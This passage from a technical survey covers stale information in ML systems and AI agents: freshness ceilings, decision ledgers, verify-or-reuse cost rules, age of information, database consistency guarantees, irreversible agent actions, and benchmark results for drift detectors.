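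Later work relaxes these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence to stability however the data respond to the model, provided the learning algorithm has sublinear regret. This means that its average extra loss, compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, shrinks toward zero. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reach stability with few deployments, because launching a model often costs far more than collecting data. The stable solution can be a mixture of models, from which the operator draws one at random.

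Training language models on generated text creates a similar loop. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* cites evidence that doing this repeatedly can degrade a model and that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise it.

The 2020 theory assumes that a given model leads to the same data whenever an operator deploys it. The shoe shop breaks this assumption when it invites people to order three pairs and return two, because the same fraud model is now applied to different customers. Retraining might have been approaching a stable model before the scheme began, but the scheme changes which model is stable.

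## What theory says about acting on information that may have expired

The tests above look for a change in the pattern a model learned. An agent can also fail because a single fact has changed, such as the status of one order. The theory for that case starts from when the agent checks, decides and acts.

### The freshness ceiling

Merimi and colleagues describe a decision by six timestamps:

- t_w, when someone records the evidence
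- t_v, when the agent last verifies it
- t_d, when the agent decides
- t_r, the revision deadline, after which the decision can no longer change
- t_a, when the agent or its user acts
- t_e, when the outcome becomes known

In the restaurant example, the assistant can revise its choice until 19:00. The notice of the power cut appears at 18:40, leaving 20 minutes to change it. A notice at 19:10 would have come too late, however quickly the assistant read it.

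The age of the evidence at the moment of acting is the freshness gap plus the execution gap:

t_a − t_v = (t_d − t_v) + (t_a − t_d)

Suppose a fact changes at a constant rate λ, so that its chance of changing in the next minute is the same however long it has already lasted. Divide a period τ into n short steps. The fact survives each step with a probability of about 1 − λτ/n and survives all of them with probability (1 − λτ/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λτ) as the steps get shorter. Over the whole age of the evidence, this gives:

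P(fact still holds at t_a) = e^(−λ × freshness gap) × e^(−λ × execution gap)

The first factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the agent verifies the fact at the moment it decides. The probability therefore cannot exceed the second factor, the freshness ceiling.

Suppose the shoe shop's agent promises a customer an exchange because size 42 is in stock. That size goes in or out of stock 0.5 times a day on average, the agent's stock count is 6 hours old, and the warehouse packs the parcel 18 hours later. The count will be one day old by then, so the probability that it still holds is e^(−0.5) = 0.61. A fresh count would raise the probability only to e^(−0.375) = 0.69, the ceiling for an 18-hour delay. Packing the parcel after 9 hours would help more, raising the probability to 0.73 even with the old count.

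If a decision depends on several facts that change independently, you add their rates of change. With three facts that each change 0.5 times a day, the ceiling for an 18-hour execution gap falls to e^(−1.125) = 0.32.

### Bursts and linked changes

Real facts seldom change at a constant rate, and Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that they change in bursts. Suppose the stock of size 42 changes 0.1 times a day on nine days out of ten and 4.1 times a day on the tenth, when the shop holds a sale. Over an 18-hour gap within one day, the stock count has a 93% chance of staying correct on an ordinary day and a 5% chance on a sale day, or 84% on average. Using the average rate of 0.5 changes a day, the formula gives 69%, which is too low on most days and far too high during a sale. It is also not a true ceiling, because the real average is higher. An operator would need to know the current rate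 of change, which is harder to estimate than the long-run average.

One part of the result holds even if the rate of change varies. A fact is at least as likely to have stayed the same since the decision as since an earlier check, so a fresher lookup can remove only the risk that the fact changed before the decision.

The other assumption fails when changes are linked. If three facts about a restaurant all depend on one electricity substation, they fail together, and the ceiling for all three is 0.69 rather than 0.32. The failures are then concentrated, since one power cut spoils every dinner planned in the district that evening. Links can also be hard to foresee. In 678 test tasks, Ren and Zhang altered background records along with the records that determined the right answer. In 40 of those tasks, the two sets of changes interacted and altered the details of the correct action.

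The formula also treats a fact as lost after its first change, although some changes reverse, as when a restaurant closes for an hour in the afternoon and is open again by dinner.

### Getting news to a decision already made

Once an agent has decided, only later information can correct the decision. Merimi and colleagues separate this into routing, which means getting the news to the decisions it affects, and judgment, which means reading the news correctly for the time of action. Accuracy then splits as follows:

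accuracy = (1 − π) × K + π × [r × S + (1 − r) × F]

- π is the share of decisions that should change.
- K is the probability that the model keeps a decision that should stand.
- r is the probability that decisive news reaches a decision that should change.
- S is the probability that the model switches when that news arrives.
- F is the probability that it switches even though that news did not arrive.

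Suppose half of all decisions should change, and the model keeps 90% of those that shouldn't. For the decisions that should change, the decisive news arrives 60% of the time, and the model switches in 95% of cases with the news and 5% without it. Its accuracy is then 0.45 + 0.5 × (0.57 + 0.02) = 74.5%. The equation is true by definition for any system, and it is useful for showing whether errors come from missed news or poor judgment.

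The proposed remedy is a decision ledger, a lasting record of every decision that the agent can still revise. Each entry contains the chosen option, the alternatives, the action time, the revision deadline, the evidence, and a dossier of background facts. When a notice appears, a router compares it with the open entries and sends it to the three that match best. At the deadline, the model reads the entry and its notices, then keeps or replaces the choice.

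The router's results depend on the text it searches. A search of the decision's own text, which mentions the restaurant and its district, misses the notice of the power cut because the notice names only the substation. Searching the whole dossier finds the notice but also brings in news about trams and football grounds. As a compromise, the model writes three to eight watch conditions when it decides. These describe events that would spoil the plan and name everything the plan depends on, and the router searches them.

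The researchers tested this on invented decisions and news. In the test with indirect links, 64 of 128 decisions should change. The table gives the results for keyword search and, in the last row, for sending every notice to every open decision. A notice is misleading if it matches a dossier only through an irrelevant detail.

| What the router searches | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered (of 96) | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accuracy, Qwen3-235B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
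|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, no news sent | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Decision text | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Decision text and dossier | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Decision text and watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Nothing, all news sent | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The result in the first row follows from the test's design, although Merimi and colleagues present it as confirmation of the ceiling. A decision that receives no news stands without another model call. Half of the decisions should stand, so exactly that half come out right, and the test cannot show whether facts expire exponentially.

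Claude's errors came mostly from missing news. The two weaker models switched when decisive news arrived but also abandoned many good plans. When the researchers delivered only the notices related to each plan, Claude was right 99.2% of the time and Ministral 59.4%. Ministral and Qwen3-235B abandoned every plan where the reported disruption would end before the activity began, because they reacted to the announcement without checking its dates.

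In another test, with 75 decisions, the notices named the chosen option or something mentioned in the decision text. Searching that text was enough to deliver every decisive notice, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.7%. Sending it every notice raised the score to 100% but used about four times as many tokens. Selective routing therefore mainly saves money for strong models, but it also prevents mistakes by weak ones.

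Each invented decision had two options and one deadline, and in the test with indirect links, exactly two notices concerned each plan. Real news is longer and its relevance is less certain, so the percentages may not apply to it. The ledger also treats every notice as true, so a forged one could cancel a sound plan. It cannot catch changes that nobody publishes, such as a reassigned phone number.

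### When a check is worth its cost

An agent with a saved result can trust it, verify it or redo the work. Ren and Zhang compare the three by expected cost. Let p be the probability that the saved result is stale and L the cost of acting on a wrong one. If a check always detects a stale result, the costs are:

- Trust: C_reuse + p × L
- Verify: C_verify + p × C_solve + (1 − p) × C_reuse
- Redo: C_solve

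C_reuse is the cost of using the saved result, C_verify the cost of checking it, and C_solve the cost of redoing the work. The probability that the result has expired is p, and L is the added loss from using it if it has. Checking the result, and redoing the work only if it has expired, has a lower expected cost than always redoing the work if C_verify < (1 − p)(C_solve − C_reuse). It has a lower expected cost than using the result unchecked if C_verify < p(L − C_solve + C_reuse).

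In their tests, an agent without memory spent about 3.3 cents on tokens for each task it solved in an unchanging world. Suppose redoing the work costs that much, reuse costs 0.1 cents, a check costs 0.4 cents, and 1% of saved results are stale.

| Policy | Expected cost if an error costs 10 cents | Expected cost if an error costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.20 cents | 50.10 cents |
| Verify | 0.53 cents | 0.53 cents |
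| Redo | 3.30 cents | 3.30 cents |

Trusting the saved result is cheapest for the minor 10-cent error, and checking it is cheapest for the $50 mistaken payment. Checking becomes worthwhile when the chance that the result is stale passes about 5.9% for the 10-cent error and about 1 in 12,500 for the $50 error. If the fact changes at a constant rate of 0.5 times a day, the chance of staleness reaches those levels after 2.9 hours and 14 seconds respectively, so an agent that sends money should in practice check every time. Redoing the work is cheapest for the payment only if more than 87.5% of saved results are stale.

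The amount of work a check takes also matters. Ren and Zhang simulated 5,000 configurations of facts and questions. For answers that depended on one fact, verifying took 6.0 units of work on average and redoing the answer took 11.5. For answers that added up many facts, both took 11.5, because checking meant reading everything again.

A partial check takes less work but can miss a change. For example, an agent that confirms a user's most-played song by rechecking only the previous top three will miss a song that jumps from tenth place to first. A check that covers too much can reject results that are still valid. In the simulation, comparing the full state of the world rejected 41% of valid results for questions of this kind, because irrelevant facts had changed.

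The cost rule also assumes that redoing the work gives the right answer and that nothing changes between the check and the act. The second assumption fails whenever the execution gap is long.

A system that uses a fact continuously, instead of acting on it once, needs a rule for how often to refresh it. *Optimal Update Times for Stale Information Metrics Including the Age of Information* (Ferguson and Kleinrock, 2023) proves that it is best to refresh when the information's current value per unit of time has fallen to the average net gain per unit of time since the last refresh. One example is a cached file, a local copy whose chance of still being current decays exponentially, as in the freshness ceiling. If an accurate copy is worth $1 a day, the original changes 0.5 times a day on average and a refresh costs 40 cents, the best interval is about 1.65 days. If a refresh costs more than $2,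 the average amount a copy would earn if it were never replaced, refreshing is never worthwhile.

### Why faster updates can make data older

Age of information measures how old the newest received data are. If the newest received update was generated at time u, the age at time t is t − u. The age grows steadily and drops whenever a newer update arrives.

Frequent updates would seem to keep the age low, but they can form a queue. Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser analysed this problem in 2012, and Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, survey the work that followed. In the simplest case, updates arrive at random, take a random time to process, and wait their turn in order of arrival. The average age is then:

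average age = (1/μ) × [1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)]

Here μ is the number of updates the system can process per minute, and ρ is the load, the arrival rate divided by μ. The term 1/ρ is large when updates are rare, and the last term is large when they queue. Suppose the shoe shop's warehouse sends stock counts that take an average of one minute each to import. The average age is 11.0 minutes at a load of 10%, 3.5 minutes at 53%, and 10.2 minutes at 90%. It is lowest near 53%, when the importer is idle almost half the time. Above that load, each extra count delays the ones behind it, so counts are already old when the shop imports them.

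Replacing waiting updates with newer ones removes most of the staleness. If the importer keeps only the newest waiting count, the average age at 90% load falls from 10.2 minutes to 2.5. However, interrupting a count already in progress can make the data older. If every import takes exactly one minute and each new count restarts it, almost no imports finish when counts arrive fast enough, and the age grows without limit.

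Replacing an older update with a newer one is safe only when the newer one makes the older one redundant. This is true of stock counts, but not of messages that cancel different orders.

Deciding more often doesn't solve the problem either. *Age of Information Upon Decisions* (2018) measures how old the data are when a system makes a decision. It shows that when the system processes updates in order of arrival, the average age depends on how quickly updates arrive and how quickly the system processes them, not on how often it decides. An agent that checks the same slow feed twice as often makes twice as many decisions, but on data that are just as old on average.

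Age is also only a proxy for error. Yates and colleagues explain that as data age, estimation error levels off for some quantities but grows exponentially for unstable ones. If a source sends updates in response to events, error may not be a function of age at all. If a warehouse reports every change in its count and nothing else, the last count will still be right after two days without a message, provided that no message got lost.

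### Guarantees inside a database

An operator can use probabilities and costs to choose how often to check. Database engineers have also built mechanisms that rule out certain errors, as long as every change goes through a system they control.

The simplest method is to set an expiry time, so that the system discards a copy after a fixed period. This limits the copy's age but does not guarantee its accuracy. With a one-hour limit and a fact that changes once every two days on average, about 2% of copies are wrong by the time they expire. Ren and Zhang found that fixed expiry times worked poorly when changes came at irregular intervals.

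*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed that a file server give each computer holding a copy of a file a lease, which guarantees for a limited term that nobody will change the file without that computer's approval. Suppose a workstation obtains a 10-second lease on a program file. If it opens the file again after 5 seconds, it can use its copy without contacting the server. If somebody tries to install a new version during the term, the server first requests the workstation's approval, and the workstation gives up its copy when it approves. If the workstation does not respond, the server waits for the lease to expire.

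This guarantee relies on clocks, so the holder has to stop using its copy slightly early to allow for the lease's delivery time and any difference between its clock and the server's. Longer leases save messages but can delay a change for longer when a computer fails. Gray and Cheriton used a record of file access during one large programming job to calculate that a 10-second lease cuts consistency messages for an unshared file to 10% of the number needed when every read requires a check. Their formula assumed that reads arrive at a constant rate, but real reads came in bursts, which made short leases work better than predicted.

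Version numbers deal with changes that a lease has not prevented. The database raises a record's version number with every change, so an agent that read version 17 can tell that the record has changed if it finds version 18. A conditional write checks the version and makes the change in one operation, for example marking an order as refunded only if it is still at version 17. The operation must be atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all and no other operation can come between its parts. This removes the check-to-use gap for that record. If the check and the write are separate steps, the gap remains, as in Amazon's outage of October 2025, when a delayed program overwrote a newer plan with an older one after its check had gone stale.

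The condition also has to cover every fact behind the decision. If the refund depends on a parcel's arrival, which the shop records in another table, comparing the order's version will not reveal a correction to that table. A transaction, which groups several reads and writes into one atomic unit, can cover both tables. Locks are an alternative, but *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lock on each call ends before the agent has finished planning, so another agent can change the record in the meantime, and that a lock on the whole task holds up unrelated work.

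### Acts outside the database

A refund also involves a bank transfer and an email, which the shop's database does not control.

| Mechanism | Guarantee inside the database | Effect on a sent message or outside payment |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | No copy in use is older than the limit | Still limits the age of the evidence, but cannot recall the act |
| Lease | Nobody changes the fact during the term without the holder's approval | Helps only if the owner of the fact offers one, as a hotel does when it holds a room |
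| Version number | Reveals any change since the record was read | Reveals changes up to the last look, but not between that look and the sending |
| Conditional write | No write if the record has changed | Fails unless the outside service can test the same condition |
| Atomic operation | All parts happen or none | Fails, because the database can reverse its own record but not the message |

Reordering the steps cannot solve this. If the shop records the refund first and the transfer fails, the customer gets nothing. If it pays first and crashes before recording the payment, it may pay again after restarting. An error message does not prove that the transfer failed, because the bank may have made the transfer and only its reply got lost. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes this point about errors from web services in general.

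The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the sender repeats a request. The receiver records the label with the act and ignores repeats. The sender cannot provide this protection alone, since its log does not show what the receiver did. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, reviews earlier tools and concludes that their guarantees for outside effects all rely either on specific mechanisms of this kind or on proofs that exclude outside calls.

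A key also blocks only repeated requests that carry the same key. If the clerk and the agent each refund the same order using different random keys, the bank pays both refunds. A key built from the order number would stop the second payment, but no key can stop a first payment to the wrong person.

An agent that has acted wrongly can try compensation, a second action meant to offset the first, such as cancelling a booking. Compensation can fail, and it may leave some consequences in place. For example, a follow-up email can correct a mistake, but the recipient will still have read the first one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's changes.

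Some actions cannot be undone, so several designs delay them. *Cordon* (2026), a system for agents that use tools, holds back outside effects until the whole task passes a check against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. *Atomix* treats effects differently depending on whether it can reverse them. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The bookings go ahead at once because the agent can cancel them, sometimes for a fee. The email waits in a queue, and if the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings and discards the email. Mohammadi and colleagues report that in a test with 500 emails that should not go out and 500 that should, *Atomix* blocked every email it should have blocked and released the rest. This result depends on someone having correctly marked emails as irreversible.

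Even this design cannot guarantee that actions on two outside services succeed or fail together. If the system releases a bank transfer and then an email, the transfer may succeed and the email fail. The system also detects stale data only when the change passes through its own software, so it would cancel a plan after another of its agents altered the booking, but not after a power cut. Holding back an action also lengthens the execution gap, giving the facts more time to change. *Atomix* lets an operator add a test that runs just before the release, which is where a precondition check belongs.

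## Controlled tests of drift detectors

To measure how well a drift detector works, researchers have to know when and how the data changed. Records from deployed systems rarely show this, so in most tests researchers make the change themselves. They take an existing dataset, leave the first part as it is, alter the rest in a chosen way, and run each detector on the result. They count alarms before the change as false and alarms soon after it as detections.

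### The Failing Loudly experiments

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shift in images. Even a small image has hundreds of pixel values, and two-sample tests lose power with so many dimensions, so most of the detectors reduced each image to a few numbers and tested those.

The researchers used two sets of images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. They altered only the new images. In some runs they added random noise, or rotated, moved and enlarged the pictures. In others they removed some or all examples of one class, or made small changes designed to fool a classifier. Each detector then compared between 10 and 10,000 new images with unaltered ones at the 5% significance level.

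The best combination reused a classifier that had learned the ten classes from the old data:

1. The classifier gives each image ten probabilities, one per class.
2. For each class, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the probabilities of the old images with those of the new ones.
3. The detector raises an alarm if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

Dividing the level among the tests in this way is called the Bonferroni correction. A second method tested all the numbers at once with the maximum mean discrepancy. It worked best with an untrained autoencoder, a network with random weights that compresses each image. A third method used a domain classifier, which learns from half the images to tell old from new and raises an alarm if it beats chance on the other half. The table gives the share of imposed shifts that each method detected.

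| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, one joint test | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

These averages mix easy and hard cases. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. When images were removed from a single class, it detected the change in only 7% of runs with 200 images and 70% with 10,000, partly because one class makes up a tenth of the data. Removing images from one class is a label shift, the only kind of shift for which Lipton and colleagues had justified testing a classifier's predictions. The method did much better on strongly rotated or noisy images, where that justification does not apply.

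The detector also raised an alarm on the unaltered MNIST dataset. Its training and test sets were supposed to be random samples from the same pool of digits, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open. The difference was real but did not harm the classifier. An alarm on supposedly unchanged data can therefore be correct, which makes false alarms harder to count.

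### False alarms on unchanged data

A deployed monitor repeats its test every day, so false alarms accumulate. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 usable records of people, each with 14 features such as age. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. Singh counted the days with an alarm and averaged the count over five repetitions.

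Three of the five detectors were the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the maximum mean discrepancy and the population stability index. The index had an alarm threshold of 0.2. A fourth, least-squares density difference, estimates the difference between two distributions directly instead of estimating each one first. The fifth, adversarial validation, is a domain classifier that separates old records from new ones. It raises an alarm if its AUC, a measure of how well it separates them, reaches 0.6. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

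| False alarm days out of 30 | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

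The index raised an alarm every day with 50 records and never with 300 or more. According to its chi-square approximation, with ten bins and 50 records, chance alone takes the index above 0.2 for about 35% of features, so an alarm on at least one of 14 features is almost certain each day. But the approximation predicts hardly any alarms at 150 records, where Singh counted 12. This may be because the approximation is poor for bins that hold very few records.

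Singh then increased everyone's age gradually over ten days. The next table shows the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm, and the average time to its first alarm.

| Detector | Shift of 5 years | Shift of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 30%, first alarm after 7.4 days | 90%, after 2.0 days |
| Population stability index | 40%, after 5.2 days | 84%, after 2.6 days |
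| Density difference | 8%, after 7.0 days | 74%, after 3.6 days |
| Adversarial validation | None | 46%, after 6.4 days |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | None | None |

This result agrees with Rabanser and colleagues that simple separate tests perform well compared with joint ones. But the design favours separate tests, because the shift is entirely in age and a joint test dilutes it among 13 features that have not changed.

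Singh tried the Bonferroni correction and reports that it cut false alarms substantially, but in the paper's detailed results the number of alarm days is the same with and without it at every batch size. An uncorrected test at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about 1.5 of 30 unchanged days. The maximum mean discrepancy test averaged 0.18 alarm days across all batch sizes, close to the 0.2 expected at the corrected level of about 0.7%. The "standard" figures may therefore already include the correction, and they cannot show how much it helps. Dividing the significance level by the number of features makes little sense for a joint test, which runs once a day however many features there are.

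### What a faster alarm costs

Almost every detector computes a statistic and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that a lower threshold lets the detector catch drift sooner but causes more false alarms.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, measured the trade-off for detectors that monitor a model's errors. ADWIN compares older and newer errors within a window of adjustable length, CUSUM adds up deviations from the expected error rate, and DDM reacts when the error rate rises significantly. On an artificial stream with gradual drift, and with a naive Bayes classifier as the model, the results were:

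| Detector | Cases between false alarms | Average delay in cases | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |

ADWIN took about a fifth as long as DDM but raised about 25 times as many false alarms. The choice of model can reverse such a ranking. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive, DDM raised a false alarm every 1,408 cases and fell from first to last among the three detectors on a common score that combines the three columns.

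Test results also depend on the scoring rules. Iovine and colleagues open a detection window of fixed length at each drift. The first alarm inside the window counts as a true detection, later alarms inside it are repeats that carry no penalty, and any alarm outside it is false. If the first alarm comes one case after the window closes, it counts as false and the drift counts as missed. Their overall score multiplies the share of drifts detected, the share of non-repeated alarms that are true, and one minus the average delay as a fraction of the window. A detector that finds 80% of drifts, with a quarter of its non-repeated alarms false and an average delay of half the window, scores 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30.

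The study used this score to compare ten detectors, all with default settings, on 16 streams. ADWIN ranked highest for finding drifts but was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, raised few false alarms but responded slowly. No detector was best on every measure, and most did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift.

A fairer comparison first gives every detector the same false alarm rate. *What Changed* (2026) tunes each detector on unchanged streams until it raises no alarms. DDM and one of its variants still raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page-Hinkley stopped raising them only with a threshold so high that it missed every drift in one of the standard artificial streams. The error-based detectors that could be tuned to raise no false alarms on unchanged streams still raised alarms under pure covariate shift. The paper counts those alarms as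 mistakes because an alarm implies a need to retrain, but the model's errors may have increased if the new inputs fell where it was weak.

A detector that raises alarms constantly can catch every drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* reports that GMA, which monitors a moving average of errors, caught 97% to 100% of the drifts introduced into the data, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. SEED, among the best of the 14 detectors overall, caught 58% of the abrupt drifts created by giving one class the label of another.

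A detector like GMA can still look good if the test measures only the accuracy of a model that retrains at each alarm, because frequent retraining helps accuracy even when the alarms are meaningless. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality* (2026) cites a finding by Albert Bifet that rebuilding a classifier at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than using any detector he evaluated.

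The framework's results also support the theory about inputs. A detector that monitored only the features scored 0.98 out of 1 when the researchers abruptly shuffled the order of the features, and 0 when they changed the labels. It also scored 0 when they dropped many cases of one class. That change does affect the inputs, so the detector had the information it needed but was not sensitive enough to detect the change.

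### Text and language-model embeddings

To test text for drift, researchers usually convert it into embeddings, lists of numbers in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. The test in *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the embeddings of old and new texts, finds each old text's nearest neighbours in the pool, and counts how many are also old. If nothing has changed, old and new texts mix freely. A high count means that the old texts cluster apart from the new ones.

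One study used scientific abstracts, some written by people and some by GPT-4, to simulate a change in who writes the text. Most of the tests it compared detected the difference reliably at moderate sample sizes. The study's own test had trouble with false alarms because a formula for its threshold assumed conditions that real embeddings do not meet.

The researchers solved this by randomly reassigning the labels "old" and "new" many times, recalculating the count each time, and setting the threshold by how high the count got by chance. False alarms then stayed close to the intended 5%, and the test kept most of its power. Comparisons on artificial data with 250 cases per sample did not identify a single best detector. The maximum mean discrepancy was among the best at detecting a change in the average, while the neighbour test was best at detecting a change in spread.

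Both kinds of test require someone to decide in advance how to measure a difference. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, remove that requirement by extending the gambling method described earlier:

1. Using only past data, the monitor chooses a scoring rule that should give high scores to changed texts and low scores to old ones.
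2. It scores the next text and subtracts the average score of a calibration set, a fixed sample of texts from before any change.
3. It bets that the difference will be positive, updates its wealth, and raises an alarm once the wealth passes a threshold.

The monitor can revise its rule after every text without making the bets unfair, because it fixes each rule before receiving the text that rule will score. The rule can come from a classifier trained on embeddings or from a language model that proposes a concept in words, such as "the note describes a telephone visit".

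The guarantee limits how often false alarms occur on average, and it is exact only as the calibration set becomes very large, though 30 texts were enough in experiments. On three real datasets of text and images, one of them from a clinical AI scribe (software that drafts medical notes), monitors that revised their rules detected shifts sooner than fixed ones at the same false alarm level. Monitors that used language-model concepts were fastest when a shift affected only a few things that words could describe. The mathematics assumes that cases are independent, but successive notes by the same doctor about the same patients are not.

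### Aerial images and computing time

Researchers usually count detection delay in cases, but a detector on a drone also takes time to compute. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) measured this computing time for three open-source tools in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two independently gathered collections, using only the types of scene that the collections shared. On one of the new collections, the shift lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small image network, from 98.2% to 84.4%, and that of a larger vision transformer from 98.8% to 91.5%.

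Alibi-Detect and NannyML, two of the tools, collect a window of 16, 32 or 64 images and compare the classifier's internal representations of these images with its representations of the old ones. Larger windows generally improved detection. With ResNet-18, one Alibi-Detect method, the Cramér-von Mises test, detected most shifted windows of just 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance detected few at that size. The same method could do well with one network and badly with another. Each method's score was the share of shifted windows it flagged, so a method could get a perfect score by flagging every window, including unshifted ones. The population stability index flagged almost all of Singh's small batches.

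PyTorch-OOD, the third tool, scores each image separately. Its methods took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image but separated old from new images poorly, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.77. At a 95% true positive rate, their false positive rate was 83% to 88%.

Software and hardware also affected speed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, and two more complex tests ran faster still because they used a graphics processor. These times exclude running the classifier and waiting for the window to fill. A drone that takes one usable picture per second needs 64 seconds to fill the largest window, so saving a few milliseconds of computation would barely shorten the delay. The saving matters more for a tool that checks images one at a time.

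### Whether imposed shifts are realistic

Critics object that these tests are simpler than real conditions. In reviews published with the paper, NeurIPS 2019 reviewers pointed out that *Failing Loudly* used only images and ignored the order in which data arrive. A real change seldom starts at a known moment or affects only one feature.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* imposes changes on seven real datasets. This keeps their irregularities while giving each drift a known date, which is needed to count the drifts a detector misses. Its rankings of detectors on artificial streams were broadly similar to those on real data, which is some evidence that the choice of data does not determine the rankings.

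But the researchers first shuffle each dataset to remove existing drift, which, as they acknowledge, also removes weekly, seasonal and all other patterns in time. A shop's Monday orders can differ from its Sunday orders every week without anything being wrong, and a test on shuffled data can't show whether a detector would ignore that difference. Singh's random batches have the same weakness, so both designs probably underestimate the false alarm rate in ordinary use.

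Almansour and Tonguz avoid artificial changes by using separate collections of photographs, but these differ in place, camera and season, so they cannot tell which difference a detector responded to. Iovine and colleagues argue that adding datasets would not help as long as studies score alarms by unclear rules. That is true for comparing detectors, but clear rules alone cannot show how a detector would perform on a live system.

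### From detecting a shift to estimating its harm

Detectors can also report shifts that don't reduce a model's accuracy. In one test by Rabanser and colleagues, the old images showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The detectors correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

The researchers proposed a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. A domain classifier picks out the new cases that look least like the old ones, a person labels them, and the engineer checks how often the model gets them wrong. In their experiments, this took between a hundredth and a thousandth of the labels a full check would need. One reviewer considered the idea too preliminary and objected that it assumes someone can supply those labels. The method also examines only the most unusual cases, so a model could fail on them while its overall accuracy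 hardly changed.

Leest and colleagues estimate the harm without new labels by recreating the current conditions on old data. Their method, counterfactual model testing, relies on records that many data pipelines already keep, such as whether a join between two tables succeeded or how old a stored summary was. It has four steps:

1. Compare these records with those from an earlier period to find out which parts of the pipeline have changed.
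2. Reproduce each fault in old cases with known outcomes. If age is now missing for 60% of customers, delete it for 60% of the old ones and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old cases so that their unaffected features match those of current customers.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

To estimate what a repair would gain, the engineer repeats the test with one fault removed and takes the difference.

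The study added six kinds of fault to real datasets in which the population also differed between periods or groups. The table shows the difference between the estimated and true F1 scores, in hundredths, for each set of changes the test reproduced.

| Data and fault | Neither | Population only | Fault only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets, missing values | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
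| Music subscribers, stale activity data | 11.4 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 8.5 |
| Music subscribers, inconsistent data | 11.3 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| Loans, missing values | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimate, but for the loans, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better one. The error also remained large for subscribers whose activity data were one or two weeks old. Step 3 can use only features that are still reliable, so if subscribers have started listening less, neither the test nor the model can detect that change while the activity data are stale.

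A simulated 12-week run of the music service shows that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its harm. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little. A wrong table of payment types did more damage. In week 12, replacing an increasingly stale summary of activity with a fresh one would have lowered the F1 score. With fresh data, the model's warnings about departing customers were more precise, but the model missed more of the customers who left.

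Leest and colleagues say they simulate faults so that they can run the same cases with and without a fault and measure its effect directly. They acknowledge that real faults can spread through a pipeline in more complicated ways. Their main tests also assume that engineers have correctly identified each fault. With four faults at once, the estimates got worse when engineers had identified fewer of them.

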